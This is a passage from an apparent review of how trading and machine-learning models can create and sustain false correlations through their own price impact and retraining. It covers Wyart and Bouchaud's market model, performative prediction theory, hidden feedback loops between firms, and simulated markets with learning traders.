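The assumption about price impact may be wrong in the other direction. The model makes impact proportional to order size, but Bouchaud describes measured impact as "neither linear in volume nor permanent". Under the square-root law, *g* rises as orders shrink, so the false correlation in the web-search example would fall from 20 basis points to 10, then 7.1, then 5.9, and eventually settle at 5. At that point the program buys 0.25% of the day's volume, which moves the price by exactly the amount the program forecast. That order is still large enough for the square-root law to apply.

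So a system can start with a *g* of 0.5 and still never unlearn its false pattern. It could unlearn the pattern if it did not trade on forecasts smaller than its trading costs. Most sensible programs follow this rule, but the model does not include it. The model also treats price impact as permanent. In real markets some of the impact fades, and if it fades within the period whose return the system scores, *g* is lower.

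The last assumption is that nobody knows *b*. If some traders knew that the signal was worthless and sold whenever the pattern-seekers bought, their orders would subtract from *N*. Fifty such sceptics would cut the *g* of a hundred pattern-seekers from 1 to 0.5. A few sceptics could therefore remove a false correlation that a few pattern-seekers had created.

In this model, a sceptic has no reason to sell, because the impact of the pattern-seekers' buying never fades and betting on a reversal earns nothing on average. Sceptics would have more to gain in a real market, where some of the impact does fade. Wyart and Bouchaud give only a partial explanation. They think nobody knows the fair price of a share to better than a factor of about two, so traders who rely on value will stay out until the price is badly wrong. For a share with a daily volatility of 3%, random movements take about 1,000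 days to add up to an error of that size. This explains why nobody corrects the price level, but not why sceptics stay out, since they can know that web searches are meaningless without knowing what the share is worth.

### What the price records show

Wyart and Bouchaud offer two pieces of evidence that real markets have conventions. One is the changing correlation between US stocks and bonds. In the early 1990s, the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index and an index of 7-to-10-year bonds had a strong positive correlation of about 0.5. Traders had a plausible explanation, which was that when long-term interest rates fall, bond prices rise, borrowing becomes cheaper and shares look more attractive. At the end of 1997, after several extreme days in both markets, the correlation quickly turned negative. By early 2003, the negative correlation was stronger than the positive one had been.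 Traders had a plausible explanation for this too, which was that frightened investors sell shares and buy safe government bonds.

For *g* above 1, the model predicts this kind of abrupt flip, set off by extreme events. But both stories could be true at different times. If investors mainly worry about inflation, bad news lowers the prices of both bonds and shares. If they mainly worry about a recession, bad news lowers share prices and sends money into bonds. The Asian financial crisis reached Western markets in the autumn of 1997, so investors had a real reason to change what they worried about. In that case *b* changed sign, and no false belief was necessary. The measurement also doesn't quite match the model, because it compares returns on the same day, while the model's traders use today's signal to predict the next return. Wyart and Bouchaud argue that a predictive link over minutes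 would show up as a same-day correlation. That is correct, but any common cause would also produce one. A single flip is also very little evidence for a theory about how often flips happen.

The other piece of evidence comes from the Dow Jones from 1900 to 2003. Here the signal is the previous day's price change. A positive correlation means that rises tend to follow rises, and a negative one means that falls tend to follow rises, so the two conventions are trend-following and contrarian trading. They cancel out over the long run, so the average correlation for the whole period could be close to zero even if traders had followed one or the other every year. Wyart and Bouchaud therefore calculated a moving estimate of the correlation, with a memory of 1,000 days. For comparison, they multiplied each daily return by +1 or −1 at random, which keeps the size of every price move but removes any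 relation between one day's direction and the next.

The real estimates strayed much further from zero than the scrambled ones, and some stayed at a similar level for decades. They were positive for most of the century, especially from the 1950s to the 1980s, and negative after the crash of 1929. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the real and scrambled estimates had the same distribution. That result probably overstates the evidence, because the standard version of the test treats every value as independent. Estimates with a memory of 1,000 days barely change from one day to the next, so a century provides fewer than 30 independent ones. Still, when Wyart and Bouchaud looked at two periods separately with a memory of 100 days, the estimates again leaned positive in 1950–1980 and negative in 1929–1937, so daily returns probably did have some persistent structure.

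It's much less clear that self-confirming trades caused it. Large investors who spread their buying over several days produce a positive correlation without believing in any pattern, as the paper notes. When some shares in the index trade late, part of today's news can also show up in tomorrow's index. The comparison with scrambled returns rules out pure chance, but not these causes. The data also don't look much like the model with a fixed *g* above 1, which should produce two equally common conventions and sharp flips between them. In the Dow Jones, positive correlations dominated, and many changes were gradual.

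To account for this, Wyart and Bouchaud suggest that *g* rose and fell over the century and was higher for trend-following than for contrarian trading. Both ideas are reasonable, but a *g* that can change over time and with the sign of the correlation can fit almost any history. In the model, contrarian trading also makes prices less volatile over periods longer than a day. The early 1930s fell in the contrarian period, but Bouchaud's chart of the Dow Jones shows that volatility stayed high for years. A large enough outside shock could explain that, but it would be further evidence that outside events were driving prices.

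An independent measurement of *g* would help much more than another long price history. It would require records of who traded, what they were predicting and how far their orders moved the price.

### Correlations between assets

The correlations between a fund's assets affect its risk, because two shares that fall together offer less protection than two that fall at different times. Trades based on these correlations can also strengthen them. If many investors buy the same mix of shares, their orders push all of those shares up together, and the next estimate of the correlations will include some of this common movement.

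Raffaelli and Marsili, in *Dynamic instability in a phenomenological model of correlated assets*, model investors who use past data to choose the least risky portfolio that meets two conditions: they must invest a total of *W*, and they must earn a target return *R*. Trading in that portfolio moves prices, which changes the correlations and therefore the best portfolio. Things remain stable only while *W* is below a critical volume:

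> W* = (n / 2k) · [√(average of m² + 4kR / n) − average of m]

Here *n* is the number of assets, *k* is the average price impact, and *m* is the average return each asset would have had without these investors. Greater price impact lowers the critical volume. In one simulation with 20 assets, the critical volume was about 0.25, and the correlations were already fluctuating sharply at a volume of 0.245.

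As with *g*, problems begin before W reaches the threshold W*. Swings in the strongest common movement of the shares grow as 1/√(W* − W), so they double each time the distance to the threshold shrinks to a quarter. Investors can reduce these swings by estimating correlations over a longer period, but only while W is below the threshold.

The threshold W* arises because, beyond it, the investors' own buying raises returns so much that every portfolio earns more than *R*. Real investors would hardly object to beating their target, so the exact location of W* may depend heavily on the model's requirement that they earn exactly *R*. Raffaelli and Marsili report that the instability survives several changes to the model, such as adding groups of investors with different targets, but each group must still meet its own target exactly.

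They also fitted the model to the shares in four stock indices, from Germany, Canada, the United States and Australia, mostly between 1997 and 2005. The fitted values clustered just below the critical volume. The researchers suggest that markets might settle there naturally, as investment grows until the extra risk discourages any more. The fitting method recovered the correct values from artificial data, so it is probably sound. But in this model, large swings in correlations occur only near the critical volume, so a market whose correlations swing for any other reason will also appear to be near it. The introduction of the euro, which was not a result of portfolio trading, visibly shifted the German results.

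Lehalle and Mouzouni (2019), in *A Mean Field Game of Portfolio Trading*, look more closely at how orders distort a measured correlation. They model a large crowd of traders, each with shares to buy or sell by the end of the day, who choose their speed by anticipating the crowd's average trading. (This is the "mean field" in the title.) The covariance that someone would calculate from the resulting prices splits neatly in two:

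> measured covariance = true covariance + excess from the crowd's orders

The excess is larger when orders have more price impact and when the amounts that traders start with vary more from day to day. Trading alone can create a false correlation between two unrelated shares, provided that traders tend to have orders in both on the same days. In the simulations, the distortion was greatest in the morning and disappeared by the close, when the traders had finished.

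Lehalle and Mouzouni then examined 176 US stocks in 2014, using five-minute intervals. For nearly all of them, prices varied most at the times of day when the balance of buying and selling varied most. Across the day, the correlation between these two variations was 94% for Google and 84% for Intel. Volatility and covariance are normally high in the morning and lower by midday. When the researchers kept only the intervals in which buying and selling nearly balanced, this daily curve flattened, as the model predicts. But those intervals are also likely to contain little news, and news can both move prices and unbalance orders. The result is consistent with traders creating some of the measured covariance, but it doesn't show how much.

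This model also covers only part of the loop, because its traders distort the measured correlations but never re-estimate them or change their behaviour in response. It therefore has no threshold above which an error sustains itself. It does show that such an error could begin without any statistical mistake, since ordinary brokers can distort the correlations just by carrying out their clients' instructions.

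### Does AI adoption raise the multiplier?

If many firms use similar AI systems, more of them may follow the same signals, which would raise *N* in the hundred-traders formula without adding any traders. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to measure a related danger. They define a feedback term:

> r = φ · ρ · β / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ measures how much their signals have in common, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to the asset's real value, and λ′ is the price impact of orders; *r* is not a return. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), the same form as the exaggeration of a true correlation, 1/(1 − g). Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with this kind of feedback produces such a multiplier. They estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28, and put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35,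 which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger than without AI.

Even the top of that range is well below 1, and *r* measures something different from *g*. In the equations, if the price rises above the asset's real value, the real value rises by β times the gap, for instance because a company with a higher share price can borrow more cheaply. A mistaken belief then becomes partly true. The paper describes AI systems retraining on prices that their own predictions have moved, which is the loop in question. But its equations for trading and prices have no step in which a system re-estimates a correlation, so we can't use them to work out how long a false one would last.

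Most of the evidence is about whether institutions are becoming more alike. Meng and Chen use 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. Among the larger managers, the average similarity between two portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where identical portfolios score 1. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology companies would also have made portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen check for both and call their causal evidence suggestive. The reports are quarterly, and two managers can hold the same shares without trading them at the same time or on the same signal.

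A more specific test compares calm and stressed markets. If AI-using institutions make the same mistakes as one another, in calm and stressed markets, the differences between their returns shouldn't grow much in a crisis. The spread of their returns was 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm periods, compared with 1.41 times for other institutions. That fits the theory, although the data included few crisis quarters.

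The estimate of *r* is much weaker. Meng and Chen infer β from how slowly the gap between prices and estimated values closes, but they admit that ordinary learning by investors could cause the same slowness. Multiplying their central values for φ, ρ and β gives about 0.12. For *r* to range from 0.15 to 0.35, λ′ would have to range from about 0.78 down to 0.34. The result therefore depends heavily on λ′, for which the main text gives no estimate.

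The position of λ′ in the fraction is also a problem. In the model, AI adoption lowers price impact because dealers can partly predict the AI systems' similar orders. Lower price impact means a deeper market, where a given order moves the price less, although the paper describes it as a loss of depth. It should therefore weaken any feedback that works through prices. But because λ′ is in the denominator, lower impact makes *r* larger, which produces the paper's main warning that risk accelerates as AI spreads. If λ′ were in the numerator, as price impact is in the definition of *g*, *r* would rise more slowly than adoption.

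## Does retraining correct the error or compound it?

When a model's predictions start to go wrong, its operators usually retrain it on newer data. This helped in the web-search example because *g* was only 0.5. Standard machine-learning theory can't be used to predict when retraining will help, because it assumes that the model's predictions don't affect the data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption and gave the field its name. In their framework each model produces its own data, so a program that forecasts a rise of 20 basis points creates a different price history from one that forecasts 10. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco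 Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication, provided that the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. For a false correlation, a forecast of zero always comes true, because a program that forecasts no price change places no orders, but retraining doesn't necessarily lead to that forecast.

### A stable model can still be wrong

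Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data that its own use produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower error on the data it produced.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a share that either rises or falls each day. When the signal is positive, the chance of a rise is 50%, plus a true effect *b*, plus *g* times the amount by which the model's forecast exceeds 50%. The stable model's forecast exceeds 50% by b/(1 − g), and the optimal model's by b/(1 − 2g). With a true effect of 2 percentage points and a *g* of 0.4, the stable model forecasts a 53.3% chance of a rise, and the share rises 53.3% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 60%, and the share rises 56% of the time. Its forecast is too high, but its average squared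 error is lower because heavier trading has made the share easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score *steering*, as distinct from learning.

Steering can favour a false correlation over the truth. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example where the only stable model is zero and zero is also the worst model to deploy. In trading terms, suppose that a program takes a position of size *C* on a worthless signal and its orders move the price by *g* times *C*. Its mark-to-market profit is then g · C². Subtract a charge for risk of ½ · C², and the result is:

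> (g − ½) · C²

If *g* is between 0.5 and 1, retraining shrinks the position towards zero, which is the correct size. But any other position has better live mark-to-market results than zero, and larger positions have the best results. An operator who picked models by those results would therefore keep the false pattern, even though the profit would disappear on selling.

A stable model can also pass every accuracy test on the data it has shaped. In the web-search example, the false correlation stopped shrinking at 5 basis points under the square-root law, so every later retraining finds 5 again. If the program's operators held out a random fifth of the days to test the model, those days would also show 5 basis points, because the program was trading then too, and no rival forecast would fit them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. *Revisiting the Predictability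 of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so no practical test can tell them apart. The operators would need passive data to discover that their program's own trades caused the 5 basis points.

### Ten retrainings

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out what happens to an error from one retraining to the next. Many fitting methods add a penalty for large estimates, which normally serves to limit overfitting. Write δ for its size. When the program retrains, the data show a correlation of *b* plus *g* times the old estimate, so the program chooses the new *C* that minimises:

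> (new C − b − g · old C)² + δ · (new C)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

> new C = (b + g · old C) / (1 + δ)

Each retraining produces a new estimate equal to (*b* + *g* × old estimate)/(1 + δ), where *b* is the true signal and δ is the penalty. The estimate stops changing at *b*/(1 + δ − *g*). Without a penalty, this is *b*/(1 − *g*), the same form as in Wyart and Bouchaud's market model. For a false correlation, *b* is zero, so each retraining multiplies the error by *g*/(1 + δ). The table shows a false pattern of 20 basis points through ten retrainings.

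| Feedback strength *g* | Penalty δ | Multiplier per retraining | Share left after ten | Basis points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 60% | 12 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 163% | 33 |
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 26% | 5 |

Retraining corrects the error in the first row and compounds it in the third. In the second row, retraining shrinks the error, but so slowly that a fund that retrained once a year would still be trading on most of it a decade later.

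Self-defeating feedback can also compound an error. If *g* is −1.05, the estimate changes sign at every retraining and grows in magnitude by 5% each time. A general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues guarantees convergence only when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In this simple case without a penalty, *g* must be between −1 and 1. They also give an extreme example in which retraining alternates forever between two opposite forecasts.

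The table assumes that each retraining uses only data collected since the last one. Many operators also keep the old data, which leaves the original chance correlation in the training set. Suppose the program begins with one year of lucky data, adds a year before each retraining and fits the model to everything. With *g* at 0.5, about 34% of the false pattern remains after ten retrainings, compared with 0.1% when the model is fitted only to new data. At 0.95, about 90% remains. Hardt finds the same slow decline for language models when developers keep adding the models' own output to the training data.

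### The case for optimism, and what it assumes

Hardt interprets these equations optimistically. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently a model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will still settle on quality, given a suitable penalty. The model's influence fades because each retraining shrinks what remains of the first model, while new data supply the true signal again.

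Retraining can correct the relative size of the estimates while leaving their absolute size badly wrong. Suppose a program uses two signals. It estimates an effect of 20 basis points for web searches, which have no real effect, and correctly estimates an effect of 5 for the second signal. Let *g* be 1.05 for both, with a penalty of 0.2. After ten retrainings, the program will estimate about 5 basis points for searches and 26 for the real signal. The false pattern will have shrunk from four-fifths of the total to about a sixth, but the real signal's estimate will still be rising toward 33 basis points, nearly seven times its true effect.

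Even the relative sizes are reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every signal. Without a penalty, a signal with a true effect of 2 basis points and a *g* of 0.9 will settle at 20, while one with a true effect of 5 and a *g* of 0.5 will settle at 10. The program will then rely more on the weaker signal. In Hardt's equations, too, the result about relative sizes no longer holds when feedback is unequal. Unequal feedback is probably normal in markets, because some signals attract far more money than others.

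The main theorems also assume that a true signal exists. Without one, retraining with a large enough penalty still works, because every estimate shrinks towards zero. Hardt's other method for handling strong feedback, which rescales the whole model after each retraining to keep its overall size the same, is less safe. When there is a true signal, it works for positive feedback of any strength, although halving the remaining error takes about 70 retrainings if the signal is only 1% as strong as the feedback. Without a true signal, retraining multiplies every estimate by *g* and rescaling divides it by *g* again, so the model never changes.

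Some funds may do this by accident. A fund that always scales up its trades to use its full risk budget will undo each reduction that retraining makes. If all its patterns are false, it could keep trading on them indefinitely, even with a *g* of only 0.5.

### Measuring *g* from two retrainings

Hardt's equations also give a way to measure *g*. Each change in the estimate is g/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so two consecutive retrainings are enough:

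> g = (1 + δ) · (second change) / (first change)
>
> b = (1 + δ) · (estimate after the first retraining) − g · (original estimate)

In the web-search example with constant *g* and no penalty, the estimates are 20, 10 and 5. The changes are −10 and −5, so *g* is 0.5 and *b* is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. If searches had a true effect of 5 basis points, the estimates would be 20, 15 and 12.5, which also gives a *g* of 0.5 but a *b* of 5. The method can therefore separate a false correlation from a true one without stopping the program. It works only while the estimate is still changing, because both changes are zero once the model is stable.

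The method needs far more data than one share can provide. With a year of daily returns and a daily volatility of 1%, each new estimate has a standard error of about 6 basis points, while the changes in the example are only 10 and 5 basis points. A *g* of 0.5 would therefore have an error of about 0.9, which makes the result useless. To reduce the error to 0.1, the program would need about 20,000 days, or 80 years, of data for each retraining. A program that traded 500 shares on the same kind of signal could collect 20,000 daily returns in 40 days, but it would need longer than that because shares tend to move together, so their returns are not independent.

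Limited data also keep creating new false patterns, as in Wyart and Bouchaud's model. If a program retrains every year on that year's returns for one share, with *g* at 0.95, chance alone will keep its estimate for a worthless signal at a typical size of about 20 basis points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on enough data will bring a model close to a stable one, but their proof requires a stricter limit on the feedback. The amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each observation, though this is a worst-case bound and real systems may need much less.

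### When the feedback changes

A program's feedback strength will change over ten years as its price impact rises in thin markets, its capital grows or shrinks, and competitors arrive. Hardt proves that the effect of the starting point eventually disappears with retraining if *g* always stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin (and, for negative feedback, above the corresponding negative limit). An occasional bad round can break this condition and undo a lot of progress. For example, nine retrainings at a *g* of 0.95 reduce a false pattern to 63% of its original size, but one crisis round at a *g* of 2 then raises it to 126%.

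If the feedback changes between retrainings, the estimate of *g* can also be misleading. Suppose *g* is 0.5 before the first retraining and 0.9 before the second. A false pattern of 20 basis points will fall to 10 and then to 9. The formulas would give a *g* of 0.1 and a true effect of 8 basis points, so the operators would appear to have proof that a worthless signal was real. Hardt notes that the calculation fails without further assumptions about how the feedback changes.

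The program can raise *g* itself if it trades more when its measured error falls. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses this kind of loop for house prices. Sellers rely on an algorithm's price estimates, the resulting sales become its training data, and the algorithm then underestimates its own error. Sellers then rely on it too much, and in the model sale prices can end up unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

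Suppose that *g* starts at 0.9 and the program increases its trading by 5% after every retraining because its tests keep going well. The false pattern shrinks to 84% of its original size over the first three rounds. But *g* has then passed 1, and after ten rounds the pattern is more than three times its original size. An operator who checked only the first three rounds would conclude that retraining was working. Limits on capital would eventually stop the growth, as the restraint term does in Wyart and Bouchaud's model.

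### Test scores that improve by themselves

In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated a house-price service using the well-known Boston housing data. The first model learned from 30% of the data. The remaining houses then came up for sale one at a time. The user either ignored the model's estimate and paid the original price, or paid a random price close to the estimate. The model was regularly retrained on three quarters of the most recent sales and tested on the rest.

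When most users followed the estimates closely, the test score rose towards 1.0, a perfect result, for both a simple linear model and a more flexible one based on decision trees. The linear model started with a lower score but overtook the other after several retrainings. Its score also approached 1.0 when users followed the estimates more loosely. With 75% of users following the estimates, the variance of their chosen prices around the estimate could be up to 1.25 times the model's mean squared error, compared with 0.5 times for the flexible model.

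The held-back sales included prices that users had copied from the model, so its score would rise whether its estimates of what houses were worth got better or worse. When a quarter of users ignore the service, genuine prices continue to enter the data, and according to Hardt these should gradually make the estimates more accurate.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, give conditions under which the measured error either shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. In their tests on 2,000 artificial observations, the error vanished when every new observation was an exact copy of a prediction. It kept growing when every new observation was a prediction plus noise with a variance three times the model's squared error. When only 10% of new observations were copies, the error barely changed. A vanishing error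 is probably more dangerous in practice, because it looks like success, while operators will notice a growing one.

These experiments used artificial data and three simple linear methods, so they can't show how common either outcome is. The effect should also be much less visible in trading, because a program's orders usually explain only a small part of the day's price movement, whereas a home buyer can adopt an estimate outright. In the web-search example, a pattern of 20 basis points on a share with 1% daily volatility accounts for about 4% of the variance. If the program's own trades caused an improvement of that size, it would look like an ordinary, believable success.

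### Loops between firms

So far each loop has run through a single model, which its developers could in principle examine. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes *hidden feedback loops*, where two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. In one of its examples, two investment companies each run a stock-prediction model. An improvement or a bug in one model can change what the other buys, although neither company has access to the other's code. The paper offers this as a warning to engineers and doesn't measure the effect.

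The same arithmetic shows how two systems that are safe on their own can sustain an error together. Suppose each firm's orders move the price by 0.6 times its own forecast, so either firm alone would quickly unlearn a false pattern. Firm A finds a false effect of 20 basis points for web searches and trades on it, while firm B has found nothing. At the next retraining, both firms estimate the effect at 12 basis points, because A's orders moved the prices that both study. B then starts trading on it too, and with both firms' orders moving the price, their next estimate rises to 14.4 basis points, then 17.3, and keeps growing by 20% with each retraining.

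To firm A, this looks like independent confirmation, since a competitor with different staff and software has found the same pattern in fresh data. Hardt's calculation would make things worse if A used it at this point. A's estimates so far are 20, 12 and 14.4, which imply a *g* of −0.3 and a true effect of 18 basis points, so A would conclude that its own trading was slightly weakening a real pattern. After one more retraining, the estimates 12, 14.4 and 17.3 would give the correct combined *g* of 1.2, but only because the two firms are now identical and the example has no noise.

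### Mistaking an action for evidence

A program's trades can mislead it even if it is never retrained and the trades don't move the price. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) examines this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item in a record from the items before it, as language models do. When such a model also acts, its actions enter the record, and it may treat them as evidence about the world.

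Suppose a model learns from the records of skilled traders. Good news arrives on 10% of days. The traders often hear it early, so they buy before 80% of the good news and on only 10% of other days. In these records, good news follows 47% of purchases. The model then buys on a false signal. If it treats its own purchase like a skilled trader's, it will estimate a 47% chance of good news and may buy more. But its purchase wasn't based on early news, so the chance is still 10%.

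The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from causal inference. The model may update its estimate based on what happens after an action, but not on the fact that it took the action. In this example, that rule keeps the estimate at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues also describe deployment as an intervention, one that sets the model and lets the data change in response.

Excluding a trading program's own orders from the data it learns from corrects only part of the problem, because its purchases also move the price. If the price rises after a purchase, the program may still count the rise as evidence for the signal that prompted the purchase. Excluding the orders requires only a record of which ones were the program's own, but correcting for their effect on the price also requires an estimate of what the price would have done without them.

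## What happens when learning agents trade in simulated markets?

Researchers can rerun a simulated market without a program's orders to see what prices would have done, which nobody can observe in a real market. They also choose which signals affect the price, so they know the true correlation *b*. Few experiments so far were designed to test whether a false correlation can confirm itself, and several that look like examples of this show something else.

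### Chart rules in the Santa Fe market

A team at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, began work on the best-known artificial stock market in 1989. LeBaron recalls in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that the team wanted to build in very little and leave the rest to evolution.

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes a simulated market in which 25 traders choose between a share with a fluctuating dividend and a bond with fixed interest. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each made up of a condition and a forecast. Some conditions compare the price with the dividend. Others, called chart conditions here, compare the price with its own past averages, so a rule might apply only when the price is above its average over the last 100 periods. Each trader uses the most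 accurate of its rules that currently apply, and wants more shares when the forecast is higher. The price then moves to the level at which total demand equals the number of shares.

A genetic algorithm discards each trader's worst rules and creates new ones by altering and combining the others. The researchers mainly varied how often this happened, which was every 1,000 periods on average for slow learning and every 250 for fast learning. They ran each version 25 times for 250,000 periods.

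When the traders learned slowly, the price settled close to the value standard theory predicts, and the traders dropped the chart conditions as useless. When they learned fast, chart conditions spread through their rules for about 150,000 periods and then stayed. Small bubbles and crashes appeared, and trading volume was 3.2 times as high as with slow learning.

Arthur and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the loop. By chance, some early rules forecast higher prices when the market is already rising. Traders with these rules buy into the rise and help it continue, which makes the rules accurate, so they survive. When learning is slow, too few traders hold such rules at once, and everyone else's trading pulls the price back.

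The traders kept rules that forecast accurately, whether or not those rules made money. Arthur and colleagues believed that scoring rules by profit instead would give similar results, but they hadn't proved it. In the earlier example of the $100 share, the two methods gave opposite results.

In 2002, Norman Ehrentreich reported a more serious problem in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*. The step that randomly altered the traders' rules was biased towards adding conditions. Fast learning ran this step more often, so chart conditions would have become more common even if they were worthless. After he corrected the bias, the traders learned to ignore the conditions at both speeds, although prices still behaved differently under fast and slow learning. The explanation could still be right about some other market, but the spread of chart conditions is no longer good evidence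 for it. The simulations still provide evidence that faster learning can make prices less stable.

### Who gets the old price?

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2017) provide a clearer case in *Self-reinforcing feedback loop in financial markets*. Their 1,001 traders see whether the price rose or fell in each of the last five periods, along with a prediction based on what followed that sequence before. Each trader has some probability of following the prediction rather than doing the opposite, and adjusts it slightly after losing money. Some are also momentum traders, who buy after a run of rises and sell after a run of falls, whatever the prediction. The price rises when buyers outnumber sellers and falls when sellers outnumber buyers. Nothing else moves it, so past prices can predict future ones only through what the traders do.

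The paper reports that self-reinforcement occurs only when "market impact" is low. Traders' orders move the price by the same amount in every version of the model, and "market impact" here means the share of that move, *w*, that the traders have to pay for. They trade at the old price, before their orders have moved it, if *w* is 0, and at the new price if *w* is 1.

A short calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a crowd of traders buys and lifts the price by *I*, then later sells and pushes it back down by *I*. Each of them pays *w* times *I* above the original price and sells at *w* times *I* below the peak, so:

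> completed profit = (1 − 2w) · I

Trading with the crowd is therefore profitable only if *w* is below 0.5. Below that value, traders imitate those who join the majority, and the population settles on either following the predictions or doing the opposite. Without momentum traders, the two outcomes are equally likely, much like the two conventions in Wyart and Bouchaud's model. Momentum traders make following more likely. Above 0.5, the majority loses money, so the traders split into opposing camps whose orders largely cancel out. With no momentum traders, the standard deviation of the price is about 45 when *w* is 0 and about 1.6 when *w* is 1.

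This does show that false patterns can become self-confirming, even for learners that judge themselves by profit. But it requires someone outside the model to keep selling to the crowd at the old price. In a real market, traders pay for much of the impact of their own orders. Under the square-root law, *w* is about 0.67, so the traders lose a third of *I*, as in the earlier calculation for impact that never fades. If impact were proportional to order size, *w* would be exactly 0.5 and they would break even. So a real program that learned from its own completed trades would probably escape this loop.

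### A setting that never settles

Many traders choose their settings by *backtesting*, or calculating what each setting would have earned at past prices. A backtest treats those prices as fixed, but trading with the chosen setting will change later prices.

In *Instability of financial markets by optimizing investment strategies*, Mizuta, Yagi and Takashima (2022) simulated a trader that repeatedly adjusts its strategy to fit prices its own trades have influenced. Their market has 1,000 ordinary traders, who respond to the share's value, its recent trend and chance, and whose orders meet in an order book as on a real exchange. The researchers first ran the market with only these traders, then used the resulting prices to backtest a momentum trader. This trader buys 100 shares if the price is higher than it was a certain time ago and bets against 100 if it is lower. The backtest chose the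 most profitable look-back time. The researchers then reran the market with the momentum trader using that setting, backtested it on the new prices, and repeated the cycle for dozens of rounds. Every run used the same random numbers, so any change in prices came from the momentum trader and the other traders' reactions to it.

The best look-back time cycled and never settled on one value. When a second trader that bet on reversals was added, both traders' settings changed irregularly. Each setting was the best choice for the old prices but not for the prices that resulted from using it. In performative prediction terms, the process never reached a performatively stable model.

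This instability is closer to self-defeating feedback than to a false pattern confirming itself. The trend wasn't necessarily false, because the ordinary traders also follow trends. The cycle is also not very surprising. If each setting always produces the same prices, and those prices always lead to the same next setting, the sequence must repeat once any setting recurs. Two traders have far more combinations of settings, so the irregular changes may be part of a very long cycle.

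The simulation by Mizuta and colleagues doesn't support their general conclusion that financial markets are "essentially unstable". Several look-back times may have earned almost the same profit, in which case a tiny change in prices could change which one earned the most. A trader that changed its look-back time only for a substantial improvement might then have settled on one quickly.

### Deep learners in a realistic market

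In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated a market for the shares of ten companies, including IBM and Coca-Cola. They estimated investors' demand for shares from the reported holdings of US institutions between 1982 and 2021. In this market, buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 2.7%.

The traders use *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network tries different portfolios, observes the return on each, and gradually shifts towards those that earned more. They have a real pattern to learn, because part of investors' demand is temporary, so an unusually high price tends to fall back. The researchers varied the number of traders and their combined wealth as a share of the company's market value. They compared the results, on new simulated data, with those of ideal traders who know exactly how the market works. The learners'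 returns in this table are calculated from the ideal returns and the gaps that the paper reports.

| Traders | Combined wealth | Ideal return per period | Learners' return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | about 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.9% |

A small trader learned the pattern fairly well, while five large ones lost money on it even though the correlation was real. The large traders also weakened the correlation, reducing the share of variation in price changes that public information explained from about 13% to about 8%. Ideal traders would have reduced it to less than 5%. The experiment's design made this weakening likely, because a trader's impact on the price always reduces its own profit. Each trader buys at a price that its own order has raised and sells one period later, when none of that impact remains.

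The learners picked up false patterns. Some market conditions look different but imply the same expected return, and an ideal trader would hold the same portfolio in each. The learners' portfolios varied widely between such conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no money in the share) to 1 (all of it). But there is little sign that the learners' price impact sustained these errors. For a single trader, the variation fell from 0.41 to 0.24 as its wealth rose from 1% to 10% of the market. If its own trades had been reinforcing the false patterns, the variation should have risen. With five traders, it rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.40.

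The learners also misread price movements. When a temporary increase in the supply of shares lowered the price, five large ideal traders would have seen an opportunity and bought enough to absorb about 15% of the fall. The learners took the lower price as a sign that investors wanted the share less, and made the fall slightly worse. A program that learns from its own impact also mistakes the cause of a price change, but here the cause was an outside event.

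Gufler and colleagues emphasise what they call a learning externality, in which each trader's experiments disturb the prices from which the others learn. For five large traders, this accounts for only about 1 of the 3 percentage points by which they fell short of the ideal. Nearly all the rest would remain even if the other traders had stopped experimenting, because each trader still responded poorly to the others' settled strategies. They point out that firms retrain their models on prices that earlier models have influenced, but they don't simulate successive generations of models, which would test the loop more directly.

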